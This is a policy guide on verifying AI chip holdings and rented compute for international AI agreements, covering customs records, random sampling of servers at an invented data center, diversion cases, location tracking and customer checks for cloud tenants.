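Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose looking for unusual patterns in customs data, such as a surge in imports of powerful GPUs far beyond what a region's declared sites need. That would work better in a large market with steady imports. In a country with one or two AI data centers, every big order looks like a surge, so the official learns more by matching each customs entry to the declaration. Wasil and colleagues also point out that a violator could evade customs analysis by using older chips or making chips locally. Older chips are the more realistic worry in a small state, which is a reason to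 extend the ledger back several years.

### The papers that identify the machines

The commercial invoice usually names the exact model and gives the price. If it lists only "servers", the official can ask the importer for the purchase order. The packing list gives the contents and weight of each crate, often with serial numbers. Both documents come from parties to the sale, so they are good for ruling out honest mistakes but less reliable for ruling out fraud.

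Export-control numbers are more useful than customs codes because they depend on a product's performance. The American system puts advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Some servers are classified mainly under another number, for instance because they encrypt data, and a ".z" at the end of that number shows that they contain controlled chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists all three groups as covered by the US rule of November 2026. An official who searches invoices only for 3A090 would miss many complete servers.

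An export licence names the goods, the quantity and the approved recipient. Since November 19, US rules have generally required one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A similar requirement, with its own exceptions, applies to the United Arab Emirates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that deliveries to US-headquartered companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. An authority in Malaysia could therefore ask a local operator for its licence, but an American cloud company there might not have one. A licence also sets only a maximum quantity, so it doesn't prove that the supplier shipped the full amount or that the goods arrived.

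The best record to check a count against is the manufacturer's list of the serial numbers it shipped, because the operator cannot edit it. Server makers need such lists to honour warranties. A small state has little influence over a foreign manufacturer, so the international inspectorate would probably have to obtain the lists and pass on the relevant part.

As a further check, Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing bank records with customs data. At an assumed price of $300,000 each, the 100 extra servers at the invented site would have cost $30 million. A purchase of that size should also appear in the operator's accounts and insurance policy.

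### Counting in the same units

Deliveries of Nvidia's larger systems are easy to record incorrectly because the same hardware can be counted in several ways. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 computing trays and 36 "superchips", with 72 accelerators in total. Ten racks could therefore appear in the records as 10, 180, 360 or 720 units, depending on whether the form counts racks, trays, superchips or accelerators. A customs entry that reads "GB200, quantity 10" could mean 20 accelerators if it counts superchips, or 720 if it counts racks.

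The number of packages doesn't show how many accelerators arrived, since one rack may travel in several crates. The ledger should record the quantity and unit exactly as the document gives them, and the converted number of accelerators in a separate column, so that a later reader can see where an error came from. The authority also needs a one-page conversion sheet for the products in the country, and someone has to update it whenever a new model arrives.

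Even a gap of 100 needs this treatment. If the clerk at the hypothetical site had been counting accelerators instead of servers, the gap would be fewer than 13 servers, and a few spare parts might explain it.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Most differences will probably come from ordinary business and poor paperwork. The official first asks the operator to explain them, then asks for a document that would exist only if the explanation were true.

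| Cause | Effect on the records | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | Servers arrived but are not on the list of installed machines | Storeroom inventory, then a visit to the storeroom |
| Repairs | A faulty server leaves and its replacement has a new serial number | Warranty return papers and the export entry |
| Transit | Goods bound for another country look like imports | Onward transport document and proof of arrival |
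| Free zones | Machines are in the building without an ordinary import entry | The zone's own register of goods |
| Transfers between sites | One site is short and another has too many | Delivery note, and the same serial numbers at the other site |
| Delays | Servers arrived in one quarter and went into use in the next | Delivery and installation dates |
| Corrected forms | The same shipment appears twice | The cancelled customs entry |

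Repairs can distort a ledger for years. Suppose an operator sends 60 faulty servers back to the manufacturer and gets 60 replacements. If the faulty servers left under a simplified repair procedure and nobody recorded them as re-exports, the ledger will be 60 servers too high from then on.

Free zones, where companies can bring in goods without paying duty, cause the opposite error. Customs law often treats goods in these zones as if they were still outside the country, so a data center there could be full of accelerators that never appear in the national import statistics. The authority needs the zone's register from the start, and may need a change in the law to get it.

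Malaysia's planned disclosure law covers only GPUs under US export controls, so the resulting records would omit accelerators from a Chinese manufacturer even if they did the same work.

### Sampling the invented site

The operator of the invented site says that all 2,600 servers are installed, including the 100 extra ones that could have been spares. It sends a new list with 2,600 serial numbers and rack positions.

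The new list removes the gap on paper. If it is true, the original declaration was wrong and 800 accelerators have no declared user. But if the operator had secretly sent 100 servers abroad, it could have produced the same list by adding 100 false entries, so someone has to check in person that the servers are there.

Checking every server would take about 217 hours if each one took five minutes, which is an assumption for this example. A random sample is much quicker. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, the official needs to check approximately this many servers:

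n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of entries on the list and d is the number of false entries the official wants to be able to detect. If the official checks n entries, the chance of missing a given false one is 1 − n/N. If it is missed, the n checked entries are all among the other N − 1, so the chance of also missing a second false entry is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all d. The chance of missing all of them is the product of these chances. Replacing the slightly different denominators with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, makes that product approximately (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the formula.

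With N = 2,600 and d = 100, the first factor is about 0.0295 and the second is 2,550.5. Their product is 75.3, so the official checks 76 servers.

| False entries on the invented list | Servers to check | Share of the list | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 3% | About 6 hours |
| 50 | 150 | 6% | About 13 hours |
| 10 | 672 | 26% | 56 hours |
| 1 | 2,470 | 95% | About 206 hours |

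Before the visit, the authority has to choose d, the number of false entries it wants to be able to detect, and the choice is partly political. Here 100 is a natural value because it is the size of the gap, which already exceeds the US licensing threshold. Lowering d to ten would take nine times as much work to catch 80 accelerators.

Repeated visits can reduce this burden. A sample of 76 has only about a 26% chance of finding at least one of ten false entries, but four visits, each with a new random sample, have about a 70% chance if the same ten entries remain false throughout. An operator planning a year-long deception would have to consider this higher risk of detection.

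A clean sample means that if 100 or more entries were false, the official would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing none of them. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the list is accurate. If even one entry turns out to be false, the authority should move from sampling to a full count.

The official must also count the accelerators inside each server, because checking only that the servers are there would not reveal missing accelerators. Suppose the operator had removed one accelerator from each of 800 servers. 800 accelerators would still be missing, but 800 entries on the list would now be false, and a sample of nine servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the affected servers.

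The formula assumes that the operator cannot influence which servers the inspector sees. The inspector should therefore get the final list of servers first, draw the sample with a random number generator, and reveal the sample only on arrival. Servers must not move until the check is over, or the operator could show the same machine twice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, similarly criticizes a US bill that provides for "periodic" audits, because a company can move equipment beforehand unless inspections are random or at very short notice. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her point is more about inspections than law.

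Checking a sample of servers from the list can show that some listed servers are missing, but it can't reveal unlisted ones. To look for unlisted servers, the inspector picks rack positions at random from the floor plan and checks that each machine there is on the list. This second sample matters more when an operator insists that the lower count is correct. If the invented operator had continued to declare 2,500 servers while the other 100 were running in the same halls, every entry on its list would have been true, and the first sample would have found nothing wrong.

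### What the inspector checks on each server

The inspector works with one of the operator's engineers, who has the right to touch the machines:

1. They find the rack and position given on the list, and confirm that a server of the right model is there.
2. The inspector reads the serial number on the case and compares it with the list, the packing list and, if possible, the manufacturer's records.
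3. The engineer displays the model and serial number of each accelerator using the manufacturer's management software. At the invented site there should be eight H100s.
4. The inspector checks that the server has power and network connections and is running.
5. The inspector photographs the label and writes down the time.

A label alone is weak evidence, because someone could move it to a cheaper machine. The software's readings are harder to fake, but the software runs on the operator's equipment. The inspector can ask the engineer to switch off and open a few of the sampled servers to compare the hardware with those readings. Tenants will want advance notice of any interruption, so the authority could agree with them on a small number of openings per visit without saying which servers it will choose.

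The inspector needs only serial numbers and a count of the accelerators, not access to a tenant's files or model, which should make it easier for an operator to accept the visit. A customs examiner could probably learn the routine in a few days if someone more technical is available to answer questions about the software.

After the first count, the authority wants to know when any accelerators move. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras mainly for this purpose. Cameras at the loading dock would reveal far less about a tenant's business than cameras in the server halls.

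### How past diversions came to light

Chips can be diverted after a legal import. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that some parties had rented data center space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. An authority that recorded only arrivals would still list those GPUs as present.

A case in Singapore also involved a chain of apparently ordinary sales. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The investigation began with an anonymous tip.

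Much larger amounts have since come up in American cases. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that in March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, though charges are not convictions. The Financial Times had earlier reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites that report in support of chip tracking. At $300,000 per server, $1 billion would buy about 3,300 servers, more than the invented site holds.

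The best-known current case, still unproven, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that four US government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules.

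A separate allegation concerns its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, as Tan (2026) notes in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If that is true, an inspector in Johor would have found every server in place, and the problem would have been who was using them. The Malaysian trade minister said on November 12 that the government had no plans to investigate. Less than two weeks later, The Jakarta Post quoted him as saying verification was under way with the relevant agencies.

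The supplier can be deceived too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The affair became public in 2024 after TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to analyze them, found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei accelerator. TSMC's shipment list would have recorded the chips accurately but named the wrong buyer.

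As far as the public record shows, these cases came to light through a tip, journalists' investigations and a dismantled accelerator, not through routine comparison of import records. That may be because hardly anyone has tried it, but it is also a reason not to rely on documents alone. An authority should have a confidential channel for reports from warehouse staff and technicians, and should check those reports against the ledger.

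### Permits and American end-use checks

Malaysia and Singapore both control strategic goods that leave or pass through their territory. Malaysia does so under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, and in July 2025 it added requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful US-origin AI chips, The Jakarta Post reports. Transshipment means moving goods between vessels or aircraft on the way to their destination. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for the same movements of products on the control list.

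Permits of this kind provide data on re-exports, often the least complete part of a ledger, and help officials exclude transit shipments from the import count. They are less useful for tracking accelerators that came in and stayed, which is why Malaysia's plan to make data centers report their GPU imports would matter. The Vanguard USA reports that the technology site Tom's Hardware criticized the minister for not saying whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. With only a total from each operator, an authority would have something to compare with customs records but little to check on site.

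Exporting countries sometimes send officials to see whether goods reached the right place, in visits called end-use checks. Wasil and colleagues use the US State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms sales as a model. Its officials can check a buyer before the government grants a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, is responsible for end-use checks on AI chips.

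As of early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. FDD Action argues that the bureau cannot keep up with smuggling on the reported scale without technical help. Even a well-organized officer could visit a large site only occasionally, and would have to prepare for each visit using documents that local agencies hold.

A national authority could offer to do the regular counts and let the American officer join some of them and choose part of the sample. In exchange, it could ask for licence records and the reports on exempt deliveries. Malaysia's minister has said that US officials who need confirmation can always ask his government. The government would need a ledger to answer them properly.

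### Location tracking in late 2026

Chips that reported their own location could make many of these visits unnecessary. As of early December 2026, no US law required chips to do this. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach an act on exported AI chips to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the act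 will probably become law, but both chambers still have to vote.

The act may not lead to automatic tracking. According to Rehman, the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year to set the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including on-site audits or inventories. Eastland's sources say the bills attached to the defence package changed little. A company might therefore satisfy the law with the kind of hand count described above.

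Meanwhile, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would itself require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This partly settles whether such tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though Nvidia never put this in writing for him.

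### How a location check works

The method that gets the most attention measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, describes it as "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, a computer in a known place. The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 400 km away.

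Slow networks can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but never closer. Several landmarks in different places can narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart explain that the secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracts it from the chip can put it in a device near the landmark and have that device answer while the real chip works in another country.

The result is also coarse. A circle with a radius of 400 km would cover all of Singapore and a good deal of Malaysia and Indonesia. That may be enough for the US government, which mainly wants to know that a chip isn't in China, but a national authority wants to know which building the chip is in and whether the operator has moved it recently.

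Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips and the systems they power. Supporters reply that the bill does not require a way to disable chips, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause to that effect. The group also says that working prototypes of ping-based checks exist for Nvidia chips. The clause addresses fears of a "kill switch" but not the broader security concern, since any new software that communicates with outside servers can have flaws.

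### Tracking or counting by hand

For the invented site, counting by hand is a better way to establish the number of accelerators than on-chip location checks. It works on H100s that are already installed, needs no help from the manufacturer, and shows where each machine is. Two officials could check the sample of 76 servers in a day. Scher and Thiergart think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering before they are used. That protection matters most if a foreign government is behind the violation, because a government could afford to extract keys.

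A count describes only one day. If a truck took away 100 servers the next morning, the authority might not find out until its next visit. Tracking could show within hours that the machines had stopped responding. It also scales better, because a country with thirty sites would need many more inspectors for counts but not many more landmarks for tracking.

However, a chip that doesn't respond may be in a smuggler's warehouse, in the operator's storeroom or in a server with a broken network cable, and somebody has to visit the site to find out. The tracking data would also go first to Nvidia and the US government, and a small authority would see only what they chose to share.

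The two methods work well together if the authority can get the data. The operator of the hypothetical site could run the tracking software on all 2,600 servers and give the authority a report listing 20,800 serial numbers. Officials would compare the report with the ledger, investigate every missing or duplicated number, and still draw a random sample from the rest. If 90 of 100 false entries had failed to report, inspectors could go straight to those 90 rack positions instead of relying on a random sample to include one of them.

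Without such a report, the authority can still ask the operator to announce in advance every server it removes. It can also put a camera on the loading dock and return at short notice a few times a year. These measures need some legal power and a few trained people, and can begin before Congress votes.

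## Finding out who uses rented computing capacity

A server can change users many times without leaving its rack, because customers log in over the internet. Serial numbers and import records don't show these changes. To track them, the authority needs contracts, invoices and computer logs, and who holds these depends on what the customer rents.

### Forms of tenancy

If the operator sells the service itself, it sees the least in the first row of this table and the most in the last. Job logs record when a job started and ended, how many accelerators it used, and which account ran it.

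| What the customer rents | Identity and billing records | Job logs | Network data | What the operator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | Operator, for the direct tenant only | Tenant | Tenant and its telecom company | Nearly everything inside the tenant's cage |
| Whole servers | Operator | Tenant | Operator has addresses and volumes | Encrypted disks and traffic, the tenant's software |
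| Virtual machines | Operator | Tenant, but the operator logs each machine's start and stop | Operator has addresses and volumes | Encrypted contents, sometimes including memory |
| A managed training service | Operator | Operator | Operator | Code and data, if the contract or the customer's encryption keys protect them |
| Access to a finished model | Operator | Operator | Operator | Text of past requests, if the contract forbids keeping it |

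A tenant that rents floor space brings its own machines and usually keeps them in a locked cage. The operator has the lease, the cage's electricity readings, visitors' badge records and the orders for network cables, but it may never learn who the tenant's customers are. According to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, operators can be liable under US export controls for restricted chips or users that come in through a tenant or sub-tenant, though they may have assumed the controls did not apply to them. The firm advises them to find out which GPUs they host, who owns them and who has access.

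When a tenant rents whole servers, often called bare metal, the operator owns the machines and the tenant installs its own software. The operator knows when each server was reserved and whether it is switched on. If it also runs the network between the servers, it can usually tell when 2,000 of them are working as one cluster, without learning what they compute. The tenant's scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, produces the job logs, and the operator normally has no copy of them.

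A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and several customers' virtual machines can share one server. The operator controls the software that runs them, so it has a record of each machine's size and hours of use. It could often read their memory too, although contracts generally forbid this. Confidential computing, which H100s support, encrypts the memory so that the operator can't read it. The operator can still see the account name and the hours billed.

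In a managed training service, the customer supplies code and data, and the provider runs the job. The provider's logs might show that one account used 512 accelerators for nine days. A customer with access to a finished model only sends requests and receives answers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the account key, chip type, time, model and number of tokens for these requests. The companies would leave out the text for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain it.

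Several of these forms can be layered in one building. A company may rent floor space, install its own accelerators and sell access to a model that runs on them. The building's owner then sees only a locked cage and how much electricity it uses, while the company has all the detailed records. An official therefore has to ask each company in the chain what it sells and to whom.

### From the tenant list to the real user

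Finding out who uses rented computing capacity is similar to the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that banks do, which regulators developed to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. A former bank investigator would be better prepared for this work than an AI engineer, but would need some technical help to read the logs.

The official starts by asking the operator to list every contract that lets someone else use its space or accelerators. Each entry should give the tenant's legal name and registration number, its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain), the form of tenancy, the number and type of accelerators, their rack positions, the dates, and whether the tenant may sublet. The accelerators on the list and those the operator keeps for itself should add up to the count in the import ledger. The official also compares the list with invoices and badge records,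 because a customer left off the list still has to pay and may send technicians to the site.

Every tenant that may sublet then has to supply the same list for its own customers, until the official reaches the companies that use the machines themselves. These companies may still be working for someone else. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. If a tenant trains a model for a client and delivers the file, the client never needs an account, so only the contract between them would reveal the arrangement.

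The next task is to group accounts that are under common control. Company registers list owners, but the official should trace control up the chain of ownership instead of just multiplying percentages. If a parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a tenant, the parent's financial interest in the tenant is 36%, but it controls both companies.

Company registers may be out of date or list a nominee, someone who holds shares for another person. In those cases, the official can look for customer accounts that share a bank account, a director or login keys, or that read the same stored dataset. A shared bank account is strong evidence of a link, but a shared internet address is weak evidence because unrelated companies may use the same office building or privacy service.

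Once the accounts are in groups, the official compares three figures for each group: the accelerator-hours it reserved, those it paid for, and those its job logs record as used. Some difference is normal. Dean and Larsen's examples of idle capacity include spare machines kept running, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In their hypothetical company disclosure, 7% of computing is idle. If the gap is much larger, the official needs to see maintenance records, because an unlisted customer may be using the time. If the logs show more hours than the group reserved, the group has access to machines missing from its contract.

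A group may also spread one job over several sites or countries. The US rule of November 2026 counts "linked" data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Officials can look for a dedicated high-capacity line between sites, heavy traffic on it for weeks, and jobs that start and stop together. These signs are weaker if developers use training methods that exchange data between sites less often.

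A national authority sees only the computing capacity rented in its own country. Suppose one group rents 500 H100s in each of two countries. Each authority sees a customer below the US threshold of about 750 H100s. Someone has to compare the two authorities' customer lists to discover that the group has 1,000. Names are unreliable for matching customers because countries spell and abbreviate them differently. A registration number or a Legal Entity Identifier, the 20-character code that financial firms use worldwide, works better.

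### Working the invented site

The hypothetical operator originally named a user for each of its 20,000 declared accelerators, but not for the 800 in the extra servers it later reported as installed. The new tenant list therefore needs another row to cover those 800.

| User (invented) | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours in 90 days | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 16,000 | 34.56 million | Who is the ultimate parent? Does anyone outside the company have an account? Does it use other sites together with this one? |
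| Reseller | 3,000 | 6.48 million | Who are all the customers, who owns them, how do they pay, and may they sublet? |
| Operator | 1,000 | 2.16 million | What are the machines for? Which accounts belong to outsiders? |
| Nobody named | 800 | 1.73 million | When did the servers go into use, and who has logged in since? |

The hours are the number of accelerators multiplied by 24 hours a day over 90 days. Tenant A's figure is also a limit against which the authority can test the tenant's declared training run.

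An official can easily overlook the operator's own 1,000 accelerators because no rental contract covers them. The operator could lend them to a favoured customer without changing the tenant list, so the official should ask for the job logs even if the stated purpose is internal testing.

The reseller rents whole servers from the operator and sells virtual machines on them. The operator's records contain only the reseller's name. Suppose the authority asks the reseller to identify every customer with at least 500 accelerators, and it truthfully answers that there are none. Its full records would show this:

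| Reseller's capacity (invented) | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Five companies, with 450, 420, 400, 380 and 350 | 2,000 |
| Forty small customers | 500 |
| Unsold | 500 |
| Total | 3,000 |

The five companies pay from one bank account and belong to the same foreign parent. Together they are the second-largest user at the site, but the authority's question did not identify them. If the parent were based in China, the group would be well above the US threshold, although each company alone is below it. If the parent were Tenant A, then Tenant A would control 18,000 accelerators but have declared only 16,000.

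Lowering the reporting threshold to 100 accelerators would catch the five companies, but the parent could respond by opening 25 accounts with 80 each. It is safer to request the complete customer list (only 45 rows here) with payment details, group the customers by bank account, address and director, and apply the threshold to each group's total.

The authority can test the reseller's claim about unsold capacity against the company's accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 2,500 rented accelerators would earn $10.8 million in the quarter. If the bank statements show income close to $13 million, someone has probably been paying for the 500 that were supposedly idle.

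### Tenants and machines in different countries

Tenant A's offices and most of its records are abroad, where the authority can't compel anyone to answer, but the authority has power over the operator and the machines. National law could forbid operators to serve a large tenant unless the contract lets them report the tenant's identity, owners and accelerator-hours. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that the US rule may force similar changes in operators' contracts and in their customers' contracts with their own customers. If a tenant still refused, the authority could order the operator to suspend its access. For records that exist only in the tenant's home country, the authority would have to ask its counterpart there or the international inspectorate.

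A rental may involve more than two countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of passing chips to China, was at one point due to rent 68.4 MW of capacity in Malaysia from the operator Bridge. A Chinese customer of Megaspeed using that capacity would have been two contracts away from Bridge and outside the jurisdiction of both Malaysia and Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

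A local firm may instead rent machines abroad. It then imports no servers and needs no large grid connection, so checks on power and imports won't detect it, but the authority can demand its contracts and accounts. The tax office may also help, because many countries make businesses declare value-added tax on services they buy from foreign suppliers. If a local AI company suddenly reports $20 million of foreign cloud services, the authority has good reason to write to it.

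The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. ChinaTalk estimates that such remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026, but warns that its model's figures are only illustrative.

If the host country's authority reported foreign tenants and the home country's authority reported its companies' rentals abroad, the inspectorate could match the two reports, as it would for chip shipments. Without this matching, a company could declare everything it does at home and run its largest job abroad. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the main ways to evade their reporting scheme. They recommend that each company state explicitly that it is not using outside computing to evade the scheme.

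### Customer-identification rules in late 2026

Researchers have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing since at least 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes rules only for services with enough AI chips to exceed a set threshold. Providers would verify the customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), keep records, and report customers that match a government's description of high risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding logs that tie all use to verified identities. Regulators would inspect the logs, and providers would have to refuse to supply large amounts of computing to unverified customers.

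In 2024, the US government proposed identification rules for foreign customers of cloud infrastructure in general. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued for a narrower scheme that covers only the development and deployment of the most advanced models. It relied partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In mid-2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described the government's rules as a proposal.

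Export controls have since introduced know-your-customer (KYC) duties for AI chips. A US rule from January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for certain chip sales to China, including that the recipient rigorously screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The November 19 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes much further and requires data centers and chip exporters to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership for links to restricted countries. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

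The rule can also apply when the tenant is from an unrestricted country. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it can apply if the tenant trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to it. The operator of the invented site could therefore fall under the rule because of one of Tenant A's clients. Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must have a licence by February 17, 2027, but the rule doesn't expressly define that volume. It is also unclear whether computing provided to separate restricted customers is added together, for example when two unrelated Chinese companies have 400 H100s each.

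An authority also needs to know what customers use the computing capacity for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centers in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk says is probably ByteDance. An authority that identified such a customer would still have to find out which machines the customer used to recommend videos and which it used to generate text or train models.

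Lawyers also disagree about rentals before November. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now says large rentals to Chinese companies have been prohibited since 2023, according to The National Law Review. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past arrangements contestable. Operators may therefore hesitate to hand over old customer files that could be used against them in the United States. An authority that mainly needs to know today's users can ask for current contracts first and negotiate over older files later.

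The host government has its own reason to find out who uses rented capacity, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau lists import restrictions and stricter chip licensing among the possible consequences. The Jakarta Post reports that Malaysia had not officially notified its operators of the rule by late November because it was still seeking clarification from Washington. The ministry says it will collect customer information continuously under its planned disclosure requirements.

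### Confidentiality and cost

Operators object that their customers' identities are commercially sensitive. A law can override a confidentiality agreement, but an operator may still fear that a competitor will obtain its customer list. Royce Tan, the Malaysian analyst, says the immediate priority should be a secure and confidential reporting channel, so that the government can identify affected facilities without exposing business secrets.

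Aggregate reporting is one way to limit exposure. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, an AI company would publish the share of its computing that went to each broad purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the detailed logs. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under great pressure to cheat.

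Publishing only totals protects customers' confidentiality less in a country with one or two sites. If the invented site published only its total rented capacity, 19,000 accelerators, the reseller could subtract its own 3,000 and learn exactly how many Tenant A has. Totals would also hide whether several of the reseller's customers have the same parent, since "45 customers, none above 450 accelerators" is true whether or not five of them do. The authority therefore needs the customers' names. Totals are more suitable for the public, and perhaps for routine reports to the inspectorate.

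The inspectorate could match customers across borders by receiving codes in place of names. A code that anyone can calculate from a company's registration number would give little protection, because an outsider could calculate the codes for every registered company and look for a match. The calculation therefore needs a secret key, and the countries would have to agree on who holds it.

Cost is a more serious objection for a small reseller than for a large operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the US rule to be onerous because companies must measure the computing they provide across their entire customer base and investigate their customers' customers. The authority can limit the extra work by asking for information in the format operators already use for their suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, for example, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers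 to 49% of new business, which requires partners to know where their customers are based.

A threshold reduces the work further, provided that the official groups the accounts first. If tracing one company's owners takes a working day, the reseller's five large customers would take a week and its forty small ones another eight weeks. For the small customers, which rent an average of 12 or 13 accelerators each, a search for shared bank accounts and addresses would be enough unless it produced a match.

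Operators may also warn that customers will leave for a country that requires less information from them. The US rule weakens this argument for American chips, since suppliers must ask about large data centers anywhere abroad. The rule has at least one gap, though. ChinaTalk says it doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing capacity in Virginia.

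## Checking a declaration about a training run

Customer records can show that Tenant A had 16,000 accelerators for 90 days, but not what it did with them. For that, the authority in the invented country has only the tenant's statement that it trained one model, with 200 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. Officials can test the statement with two estimates, one based on the size of the model and the other on the machines and how long they ran. Both need only a calculator. The declared run explains only about 24% of Tenant A's hours, and the rest of the quarter is harder to account for.

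### What a usable declaration contains

Tenant A's two numbers give a total but no way to check it. A usable declaration would contain the following items.

| Item | Why the official needs it |
|---|---|
| Total parameters, and parameters active for each token | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | Training twice on the same text takes twice the computation |
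| Site, accelerator type and number, start and end dates | Together they give the accelerator-hours |
| Number format | An accelerator's peak speed depends on it |
| Average speed in tokens per second | It reveals the actual utilization |
| Any recomputation of intermediate results | The chips then do more work than the usual formula counts |
| The model that training started from | The run may continue an earlier one |
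| Later stages, such as reinforcement learning | They can use many hours but few training tokens |
| Source of any machine-written training data | Producing it took computation too |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | They use hours but leave no finished model |
| Location of logs and checkpoints, and how long the tenant keeps them | Officials can't sample deleted records |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.

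A developer may understate a training run to stay below a legal threshold, or overstate it to explain its machine time. If Tenant A declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 10, its declared compute would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the run would account for only about 4.2 million accelerator-hours instead of 8.4 million. Checking both figures makes either lie harder to hide.

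### Estimating from the model

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Inference needs two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The backward pass does two calculations, each about the same size as inference, so it adds four operations. Training therefore needs six operations per parameter for each token.

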